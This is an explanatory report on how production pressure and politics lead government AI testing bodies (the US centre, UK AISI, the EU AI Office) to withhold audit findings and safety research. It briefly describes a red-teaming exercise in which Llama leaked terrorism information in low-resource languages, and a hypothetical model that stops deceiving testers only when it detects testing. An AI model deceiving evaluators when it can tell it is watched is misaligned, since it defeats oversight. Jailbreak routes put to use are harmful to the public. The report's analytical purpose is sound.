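# Production pressure on government AI agencies to suppress audit findings and safety research

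## What production pressure means and which government bodies test AI

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US government's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies out of public view.

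An order like that can be justified, since a report on how well a model carries out cyberattacks may help an attacker. The order can also spare an agency, or the politicians above it, an awkward result. Safety researchers use the term "production pressure" when pressure to meet output, speed or cost goals works against an organisation's safety duties. They developed the idea by studying ferries, chemical plants and spacecraft, where the organisation under pressure ran the dangerous machinery itself. A government body that tests AI doesn't run such machinery, but it also has goals to meet and sponsors to satisfy, and some of its findings make both harder.

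### Origins in safety science

The British psychologist James Reason explained production pressure in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Any organisation that does hazardous work has to protect people from the hazards of production, and protection draws on the same money, staff and hours as production itself. Spending too much on protection can bankrupt the organisation, and spending too little can lead to catastrophe. Most organisations operate between these extremes but tend to favour production, which Reason attributed to the feedback managers receive. They see output figures every day, but a year without an accident looks the same whether the defences were sound or the organisation was lucky. A manager who cuts maintenance therefore sees the saving at once and usually sees no harm for a long time. Reason also noticed that organisations tend to use safety improvements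 to increase production. The Davy lamp, for example, reduced the risk that a miner's light would ignite gas, so mine owners opened seams that had been too gassy to work.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described how production pressure affects work over time in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke; beyond the second, the staff cannot cope with the workload; and beyond the third, there is an accident. Managers look for cheaper ways of working and staff look for easier ones, and both tend to move the work towards the accident edge. Each step is small and makes sense to the person who takes it. Backup defences hide the drift, because when one person skips a check, somebody else's check usually catches the error. Rasmussen thought that telling people to be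 careful would do little to prevent this, and he wanted the people doing the work to be able to see where the edge was. Showing where that edge is is more or less a safety tester's job, and because other people rely on the results, drift inside a testing body matters more than its size would suggest.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's own rules, contrary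 to the usual account that they knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, and that years of schedule and budget pressure had shaped what everyone there counted as normal evidence and tolerable risk. She also described "structural secrecy", in which information is gradually lost as it passes between contractors and up a hierarchy, without anyone deciding to hide it.

Vaughan's account makes the subject harder to investigate. If she is right, the lack of a written order to bury a finding proves little, because production pressure can affect the work before anyone has a finding to bury. And when a finding never reaches the people who need it, that is by itself weak evidence of bad faith.

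### What a regulator produces

A regulator has outputs that people count, even though it doesn't manufacture anything. A drug agency issues approvals by a deadline, a labour inspectorate completes inspections, a police force brings cases, and a benefits office recovers money. Any of these counts can become a performance target, a number used to judge an agency or its staff.

Some evidence suggests that such targets affect safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines the US Food and Drug Administration approved in the last two months before a review deadline later had more safety withdrawals and severe warnings than medicines it approved at other times. Agency officials disputed the data, so the size of the effect is open to argument, but the mechanism is the one Reason described, in which people can see the deadline when they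 make a decision but can't yet see the harm.

The last kind of output is political. Ministers and presidents create and fund agencies and appoint their heads, and they expect the agencies' work to help their programme succeed, or at least not to cause embarrassment. Nobody writes this expectation into a target, but an agency head can work out that a report showing a favoured technology to be unsafe, or a favoured enforcement tool to be unreliable, will do the agency more harm than good.

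### Audits, misses and findings about difficulty

An audit is a check of an AI system against a standard, done by someone who did not build the system. For example, an AI company might put a filter in front of its chatbot to block requests for help with making nerve agents. An auditor might send the filter two hundred forbidden requests and two hundred innocent ones, and count how many of each it blocks. A forbidden request that gets through, perhaps because the auditor wrote it in a little-used language, is a miss. The share of forbidden requests that get through is the miss rate, or false-negative rate. If the filter blocks an innocent request, such as a pharmacology student's homework question, that is a false positive.

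Outside an audit, the student who knows that the filter blocked the question may complain, but the person who got help with a nerve agent will not. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore hear about its false positives but hardly ever about its misses, unless it looks for them.

An ordinary audit finding calls for a repair, but a finding about alignment difficulty may call for delay. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose testers train a model to stop deceiving them, then discover that it has stopped only when it can tell that someone is testing it. They have found a defect and also learned that the standard repair does not work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a news story that the European Commission has asked AI companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically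 harder to monitor. If testers confirmed those reports, no single company could fix the problem with a patch. The agency might then need to recommend delay, which is hardest to do when it is under pressure for speed.

In this report, suppression means keeping a finding from those who should act on it. An agency can do this by not publishing the finding, delaying the report, restricting who may read it, redefining what counts as a failure, or never measuring in the first place. Withholding the exact wording that defeats a model's nerve-agent filter from the public is not suppression, as long as the company that has to fix the filter gets it.

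### Who tests AI, and with what powers

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most sources from before October 2026. It tests models, often before release, for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. It also assesses foreign models, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026), and helps to write voluntary guidance, including the incident practices covered in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent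 Goes Off-Script*. It formally answers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently become an informal second superior (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It has no power to compel anyone. Companies submit models by agreement, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to heed its results.

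The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its minister. It tests frontier models, looks for ways around their safeguards and does its own safety research. Like CAISSI, its American counterpart, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer judges it more influential within its own government, partly because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISSI's, and ABC News at about eight times. The estimates probably differ because Transformer adds a government loan to CAISSI's yearly $10 million.

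The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with legal enforcement powers. It is part of the European Commission, so it answers to the commissioners, and it enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to declare.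 An open letter from civil-society groups and researchers, which Uuk summarises, urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations itself.

Legal power changes the kind of pressure a body faces but probably does not remove it. A voluntary tester needs companies to hand over their next models, so it has to keep their goodwill, which a harsh public report puts at risk. The AI Office can demand documents without a company's goodwill, but its decisions can lead to fines and diplomatic friction. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. Bloomberg noted that the cases could worsen relations with the United States, though no public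 evidence shows that this has affected their timing.

### Bodies that must also promote AI

A body has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and police it. The US Federal Aviation Administration had one for decades, until Congress rewrote its duties in 1996 after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592. The objection to such mandates is that a bad safety finding counts as a success for the half of the organisation that polices the industry and a failure for the half that promotes it, and the same director has to sign off on both.

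CAISSI comes close to this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The page also lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working for US dominance in international standards. When the Commerce Department relaunched the centre as CAISI, it said in an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. CAISSI does not license or punish anyone, so "police" is too strong a word for its testing role, but measuring American models candidly still conflicts with helping them to win.

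The AI Office faces milder production pressure, but the stakes are higher because it enforces rules. Uuk describes a November 2026 meeting where the Office reported on its enforcement and its innovation work in the same session. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, also runs programmes to spread AI through European industry. In Britain, the duty to grow the country's AI sector belongs to the testing body's parent department rather than to the body itself.

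### Capture and honest disagreement

Production pressure differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry wins over the body that regulates it. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of capture, argues that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. They do this by lobbying, offering jobs to former officials, and being the regulator's main source of information. Production pressure can arise without any industry involvement. For example, a minister who wants to announce record fraud recoveries can push a benefits office into accusing innocent people, even if no company gains from it.

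The American case shows how hard it can be to separate production pressure from capture by industry. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, called in June 2026 for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, according to the Hindustan Times. That does not look like an attempt to weaken the centre, but a company might also prefer a friendly tester with no powers to a regulator that can fine it, so the endorsement is weak evidence either way. Critics in ABC News feared that closer White House control could lead to findings being muted in deference to the tech industry. That would be an indirect form of capture, though to the centre's staff it might feel like any other instruction from above. The difference matters most for remedies, because a ban on officials taking jobs in industry does not fix a bad target.

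Experts also disagree for reasons unrelated to production pressure. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 97 of 100 trials, one tester may call the safeguard adequate while another thinks three failures are too many. A manager who holds back their report and asks for more trials may be doing good science. It looks more like pressure if the manager asks for more trials only when the results are bad, or if the standard of proof rises as a launch date approaches.

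Even these signs can mislead. On a call the evening before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers attacked their data, and Thiokol managers then overruled the engineers. People on the Thiokol side later testified that the burden of proof had been reversed that night, so that they had to show the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to show it was safe. Vaughan found that the NASA managers remembered the call as a normal, tough review of a weak set of charts.

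## How targets and political alliances hide missed detections

A regulator can hide most of what its test misses without publishing anything false. Suppose it inspects 1,000 AI systems in a year, and 100 of them break a rule against helping users make chemical weapons. The test catches 40 of those 100 and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 900 systems that obey the rule. Inspectors check all 58 flagged systems by hand, confirm the 40 real violations and drop the 18 false alarms.

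The regulator's annual report can truthfully list 1,000 inspections, 40 confirmed violations and 960 systems cleared. But 60 of the cleared systems break the rule, so the miss rate is 60%. Readers can't calculate that rate from the published figures because it depends on the total number of violations, which the regulator doesn't know either. The true violation rate is 10%, but a reader who divides 40 by 1,000 will conclude that it is 4%. The test's accuracy would also sound reassuring at 92%, or 922 correct answers out of 1,000, but clearing every system without testing it would be 90% accurate.

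### Why a better test can look like failure

Suppose the next year the regulator buys a test that catches 80 of the 100 violations. The AI systems haven't changed, but confirmed violations double. Newspapers may report that AI is getting more dangerous, and the minister who promised to make it safer has to explain why. If the regulator had published its miss rate, it could point to a fall from 60% to 20%. Otherwise, it can explain the jump only by admitting that it cleared 60 violators the year before.

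Better tests also tend to take more inspector time. Suppose one system in ten breaks the rule, and the regulator has 1,000 inspector-days a year and a choice of three tests.

| Time per inspection | Share of violations caught | Systems inspected | Violations found | Violators cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 15% | 2,000 | 30 | 170 |
| One day | 40% | 1,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Two days | 80% | 500 | 40 | 10 |

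A target for completed inspections favours the half-day test, which finds the fewest violations and clears the most violators. The two-day test finds as many violations as the one-day test, and far fewer of its clearances are wrong. But it leaves 500 systems uninspected that the one-day test would have covered, so it isn't obviously the right choice. If ministers judge the regulator only on how many inspections it completes, though, the regulator has little reason to consider the two-day test.

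### Estimating the miss rate

The regulator can estimate its miss rate by planting violations. Its auditors prepare 50 systems they know break the rule and mix them with the ordinary work without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors miss 30, the estimated miss rate is 60%.

With a sample of only 50, the 60% miss rate is an uncertain estimate. Its standard error, the typical error due to chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 46% to 74%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 46% to 72%. Even at the low end, the test would miss nearly half of all violations.

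The regulator can now also estimate how many real violators it cleared. Its inspectors confirmed 40 violations. If those were 40% of all violations, there were 40/0.4, or 100, and the inspectors missed 60. The two ends of the interval give roughly 35 and 105 missed violations.

These estimates are accurate only if the planted violations are as hard to detect as real ones. If the auditors plant crude violations while real ones are subtle, the true miss rate is higher than 60%. The inspectors also must not know which systems are planted, or they will take more care with them. US auditors have run covert tests of this kind at airport checkpoints, while researchers in Gujarat, India, instead rechecked a sample of pollution auditors' work. Inspecting 50 planted systems would take 5% of the hypothetical regulator's year. Preparing realistic ones would take additional work, but that alone is a fairly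 weak reason for never trying.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

An inspection target can also make inspectors less careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. With two tasks, the worker's pay is

w = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where b is a fixed salary, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results on each task, and a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for them. In the version they mostly use, an hour of effort costs the worker the same whichever task it goes to, so the worker puts it where it earns more.

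An inspector might have two tasks, completing inspections and searching hard for hidden violations. If nobody measures misses, the inspector earns no reward for searching, and any reward for completing inspections draws time away from it. A plain salary can then work better than a bonus, as long as the inspector takes some care without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. Their opening example is from schools, where critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

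The model also implies that the employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The regulator could give one team an inspection target and have a separate team, without a target, plant violations and look for missed detections.

The model fits inspectors only loosely, because few earn a bonus for each inspection, but promotions and budgets can have a similar effect. An article in Boston Review describes this in foreign aid, where the main measures of performance were long the number of projects launched and the money spent. Agencies therefore found it very hard to protect funding for rigorous evaluation. The employer in the model has to accept that some work is hard to measure. A regulator can plant violations and count how many its inspectors miss, so it is partly responsible if its figures leave those misses out.

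### What outsiders can infer from silence

Suppose the regulator has planted its 50 violations and knows that it missed 30. Whether it gains by keeping quiet depends on how outsiders interpret its silence.

Staying silent about a miss rate works badly for a regulator if outsiders know that it ran the test. Suppose they start out thinking that any miss rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and they expect only regulators with rates below 10% to publish. They will then assume that the silent regulators average 55%, so any regulator below 55% looks better if it publishes. Once all of those publish, the silent ones average 77.5%, which gives the next group a reason to publish. This continues until only the very worst regulators have nothing to gain by publishing.

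Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than their customers about what they sell, and Milgrom returned to it in a 2008 survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies the same reasoning to students who can choose whether to reveal their grades.

The argument fails when outsiders aren't sure that there is anything to reveal. This is the case that Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed for company managers: a manager with bad news can hide among managers who have no news. Smith sets out the mathematics, which carries over to the regulator. Let p be the chance, in outsiders' eyes, that the regulator never measured its misses. Silent regulators are then a mixture of those with no result, whose miss rates average 50%, and those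 hiding a bad one. A regulator on the borderline between publishing and hiding must have a miss rate equal to the average of that mixture. With all miss rates equally likely at the start, the borderline works out at

1 / (1 + √p)

If p is 10%, the borderline is 76%. Outsiders assume that a silent regulator misses 76% of violations, so a regulator that misses 60% does better to publish. If p is 90%, outsiders assume a silent regulator misses only 51%, so the same regulator does better to stay silent. Publishing stops being the better choice for it once p rises above about 44%.

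So a regulator has more to lose by suppressing a result if the test was announced in advance, because the announcement brings p close to zero. The announcement should also give a publication date and say what will count as a result. Otherwise the regulator can let people suppose that the test was inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller in this position, who knows that the product is poor but stays silent and passes for a seller whose test was inconclusive.

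An announcement doesn't remove every innocent explanation for silence. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), people can't assume the worst about silence if disclosure itself has drawbacks. Publishing the details of an AI test, for example, may help attackers. People also tend to trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which some players could choose whether to share information with others. They tended to withhold bad news, and many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Voters get little such feedback about a regulator's miss rate.

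Smith notes, however, that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. A regulator may also want a reputation for candour, particularly if it expects someone else to find the missed detections later.

### Why supporters of safety may prefer silence

Politicians who want AI to be safe may still prefer that nobody publishes the miss rate. A legislator who supports the regulator might learn that it misses 60 of 100 violations. Publishing this might win money for the test that catches 80, or it might help opponents abolish the regulator, which would then catch none. If the chance of getting the better test is q, and the regulator is otherwise abolished, it would catch 80q violations on average after publication, compared with 40 if the miss rate stayed unpublished. The legislator should therefore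 want to publish only if q is above one half, and in a hostile legislature q may well be lower.

This calculation leaves out the harm from the 60 false clearances, which customers may rely on when choosing a system. It also treats silence as a single decision, but the legislator will face the same choice next year and will probably choose silence again, so the weak test may stay in use for a long time.

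The regulator's sponsors may not want anyone to measure the miss rate. Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, argued that advocates of a public programme invest too little in finding out whether it works, because a credible estimate could reduce their political and budget support. A minister who founded an AI regulator and has told voters that it keeps them safe has a similar incentive.

A majority can vote against learning a fact even when the information is free. Ginzburg and Guerra (2017) showed this in *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss* with a three-member committee deciding on a reform, and their numbers can also describe a vote on whether to keep an AI regulator. Anna wants a regulator that catches violations, so she gains 3 if the regulator's test is good and loses 1 if it is poor. Bob wants one that reassures customers without troubling companies, so he loses 1 if the test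 is good and gains 3 if it is poor. Claire wants no regulator and loses 3 either way. The test is equally likely to be good or poor, and everyone gets zero if the regulator is abolished.

If the legislators learn that the test is good, Bob and Claire vote to abolish the regulator, and if they learn that it is poor, Anna and Claire vote to abolish it. If they learn nothing, Anna and Bob each expect to gain 1 on average from the regulator, so they vote to keep it. They therefore vote against learning the miss rate, even though Anna cares about catching violations. Only Claire, who wants to abolish the regulator, would vote to learn it. In a legislature like this one, calls to publish the miss rate would come mainly from the regulator's opponents, so its supporters could easily dismiss them as attacks.

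Ginzburg and Guerra found that in a committee of any size that decides by simple majority, the majority prefers not to learn the facts when the members whose votes depend on those facts split more evenly than the members who have already made up their minds. In a laboratory test with three-person committees playing for payoffs, committees chose to learn the facts about 30 percentage points less often when this condition held. Participants with more experience of decision-making bodies were more likely to vote as the model predicts, which is some reason to think the model applies outside the laboratory.

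Ignorance can still be bad for the group as a whole. Anna and Bob expect to gain 1 each, but Claire loses 3. When a minority has a lot at stake, as Claire does, Ginzburg and Guerra favour rules that make a group learn more before it votes, such as a minimum time for considering a bill.

### Why alignment research is easier to bury

People expect an announced test to produce a number by a certain date, but research on the difficulty of alignment rarely has such a deadline. For example, the regulator might also employ a team to find out whether a standard fix for deceptive models works only when a model can tell that someone is testing it.

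The director could end the team's funding before it has a result, and outsiders wouldn't know what it would have found. The director could also narrow the question to one model on which the repair happens to work. If the team does finish, its paper can stay in draft while reviewers ask for another experiment. In terms of Dye's model, p is high. Outsiders seldom know whether a finding exists, so they can't conclude much from silence.

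Agencies sometimes have good reasons to cancel projects or leave drafts unpublished. Some research questions lead nowhere, budgets are limited, and many drafts aren't good enough to publish. A cancelled project is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than a missing test score, so an agency that wants to suppress something takes less risk by cancelling a project than by withholding a score.

A British inquiry outside AI shows how easily government research can disappear. In *Missing Evidence* (2016), Sedley, a retired Court of Appeal judge, reported on his inquiry into research that the government had commissioned from outsiders. He found that some departments couldn't say what they had commissioned. He described "ghost research", which only the officials who ordered it may know about and which is lost when they leave. According to Democratic Audit's *Government buries its own research*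 (2016), the inquiry found that only four of 24 departments kept central records of the research they commissioned and published.

### Routes of suppression

The hypothetical regulator has several ways to hide its 60% miss rate from the people who should act on it, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Route | What the regulator does | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
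| Not measuring | Plants no violations | It can't produce realistic ones |
| Defunding | Ends the project before it has a result | Another project is more useful |
| Narrowing | Plants only the kinds of violation its test is good at catching | Other kinds need a different method |
| Redefining | Discards 20 of the 30 misses as unrealistic, which cuts the miss rate to 10 in 30, or 33% | Those 20 really were unrealistic |
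| Delaying | Keeps the result in draft until after the budget vote | The analysis has errors |
| Restricting | Shows the result only to the director's office | The details would help attackers |
| Not publishing | Prints the three true totals and leaves out the miss rate | Readers might misunderstand a rough estimate |
| Losing | Keeps no record after staff leave | Its filing is poor |

Sedley's evidence is mostly about delay. The head of the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that helps journalists to cover science, told him that the government held back a 200-page report on mental health when two of its pages, which linked the recession to depression, clashed with a major speech on the economy. In another case, the environment department blamed peer review for the late publication of a study of food banks. The researchers said that the first reviews had been positive and that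 concerns about the study's effect on policy had come up afterwards.

Sedley found no recent evidence that the government had suppressed research indefinitely. A government minister cited this in the House of Lords and said that the problem was delay rather than suppression (Hansard, *Government-commissioned Research Debate*, 2017). Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, wrote that Sedley had suspected a conspiracy but mostly found disorganisation, which is a fair warning against assuming bad motives. But a finding published after the decision it should have informed still doesn't reach the people who needed it in time, and Sedley thought that such a delay could do as much damage as never publishing.

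Stricter publication rules may also discourage an agency from measuring. The economist Jonathan Portes told Sedley that the more the rules prevent politically motivated delay, the more reason ministers have not to commission independent research. Sedley replied that the departments with research registers were among the most active in research. This is only mildly reassuring, since a department that does a lot of research also has more need of a register.

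### Telling suppression from justified secrecy

Some findings should stay confidential. If the regulator published the 30 planted violations that its test missed, companies could copy them. Four questions help distinguish this kind of secrecy from suppression.

The regulator can keep the 30 examples from the public and still give the full result to a legislative committee or an inspector general, an official who audits a department from inside. If only the people the finding would embarrass can see it, the secrecy probably serves them.

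The people who must fix the problem need to be able to see it. The engineers who build the test need the 30 examples. Legislators who set the regulator's budget can do without the examples, but they should know that it misses about 60% of violations.

A regulator's reason for withholding a finding is easier to believe if the regulator gave it before knowing the result, for example in a rule that attack details stay secret for 90 days. Sedley wanted departments to agree the format, review process and timing of a study when they commission it. Nicola Blackwood, the MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee, told him she thought the government could sometimes hold a critical finding until it had a response ready, especially where public safety was involved, if it explained the delay.

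Agreeing in advance when to publish isn't enough. Researchers at the University of Sheffield estimated that a minimum price for alcohol would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years. They had agreed from the outset to publish alongside the government's response to its consultation. The government rejected a minimum price on the day their study came out. Sedley concluded that the public had lost the chance to judge whether this change of policy was justified.

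*Does the regulator withhold favourable findings too?* If publishing a high miss rate would help attackers, publishing a low one would too, though perhaps less. A regulator that publishes a miss rate of 5% and later classifies one of 60% is probably protecting itself. Sedley found a similar pattern in research on immigration and jobs, where the government seemed happy to publish work that supported ministers' claims and held back analysis that challenged them. This comparison requires several findings, so it can't settle a single case.

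The answers may differ between parts of the same finding. Suppose the regulator gives the 30 examples to its engineers, keeps them from the public, and tells nobody outside the agency about the 60%. Keeping the examples secret is justified, and the engineers may well improve the test. But the regulator has suppressed the miss rate, because legislators will set its budget and customers will trust its clearances without knowing how much it misses.

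## The US government's AI testing centre, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave (red-teaming). They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST, the measurement agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, as part of a testing programme called ARIA. NIST didn't publish the report on the exercise, and insiders say the reason was political.

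The testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, did not run the ARIA exercise, but within two years it had stopped publishing its own test results too.

### The unpublished red-teaming report

The researchers attacked four products: Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download; Anote, a platform for building AI models; an avatar generator from Synthesia; and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when the researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. It also reports that other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The figure of 139 is evidence that the safeguards had many holes, but calculating a miss rate would also require a count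 of the attacks they stopped.

The exercise also tested NIST's own work. The researchers classified their findings using AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional bonds with chatbots. Some of the guide's categories were reportedly too vague to use in practice. Companies that follow the guide would have wanted to know that, and only NIST could fix it. The report therefore contained criticism of NIST, which had to decide whether to release it.

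Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, Biden's officials guessed what their successors would dislike and withheld the report without being asked. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was the reason. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. These explanations come from unnamed people and don't quite agree. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

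In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of red-teaming. The plan also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its risk framework, so a report built around NIST's existing categories would have been awkward to publish, even for officials who liked the testing.

Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so the makers of the four products probably learned about the flaws. Other developers, whose systems may have had the same flaws, didn't get the report, and neither did the people who rely on NIST's guide. The Decoder wrote in the second half of 2025 that NIST had never published the results. It is unclear whether NIST has released any of them since.

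### A new name and different duties

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. Kelly left in February 2025, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*, soon after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

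The institute came close to losing almost everyone else. On Trump's first day, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing recently hired staff, which included virtually everyone at the institute. The administration later clarified that it wasn't ordering such dismissals. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a newsletter essay from March 2025, argued for keeping the institute and increasing its funding. The essay blamed the institute's political trouble on how broadly the term "AI safety" was used under Biden, when it covered biased algorithms and misinformation as well as catastrophes. Many people in Washington seemed to think the institute was trying to make AI "woke", although its staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks and the essay's writer knew of no institute document that deserved the label. The parent agency worked much more on bias and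 misinformation, as the ARIA exercise illustrates, and the institute shared the blame for that work.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. His department assigned the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and to assess both American and foreign systems. A year later, officials in the same administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

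Some critics thought the new duties too friendly to industry. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, pointed out that the old institute was meant to work with academics and civil society, while the new centre was to be industry's main contact. But she traced this narrower focus back to the Biden administration. At the institute's first workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. Oduro had asked for every group to consider problems such as discrimination, but NIST didn't take this up.

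### A dismissed director and a deleted page

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, but he left within days. The Wall Street Journal, republished in the Hindustan Times, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, while the Associated Press, on ABC News, reported that he was fired. Some officials, whom the Journal doesn't name, felt that the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, which Trump had tried to blacklist, but nobody had told them so. If they were right, he lost the job because of his former employer and not because of anything the centre had found.

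His replacement resigned after a few months, and the Associated Press doesn't say why. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre therefore has no leader whose only job is to defend it, which matters most when someone more senior wants it to stop doing something.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI would hand over new models to the centre for security testing before releasing them. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement had been removed from the web, and its link later led to the centre's general website. The deletion is well documented because Reuters checked the site itself for *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Commerce Department and the White House gave no immediate explanation. People familiar with the matter later told the Journal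 that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI.

The deleted page contained no test results, but an agency can stay silent about a bad result more easily when outsiders don't know it ran a test. This deletion probably hid little, because news organisations had already covered the agreements, but a similar deletion would hide more if nobody had noticed the agreement.

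### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publication

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it, and when the government should share its assessments with developers and researchers.

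The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepted that secret tests have a purpose, since publishing them would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can't detect. But she objected that the order provides no way for outsiders to check the process. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to Congress's auditors. Companies that take part will presumably learn their scores, but she thought developers without a security clearance might not, even for models they had built. Many of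 the people who defend power stations and banks from hackers wouldn't learn the scores either.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to halt its public assessments. The paper's unnamed sources said the instruction applied while the government implemented the order, so it may have begun as a temporary measure. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had still not resumed the assessments.

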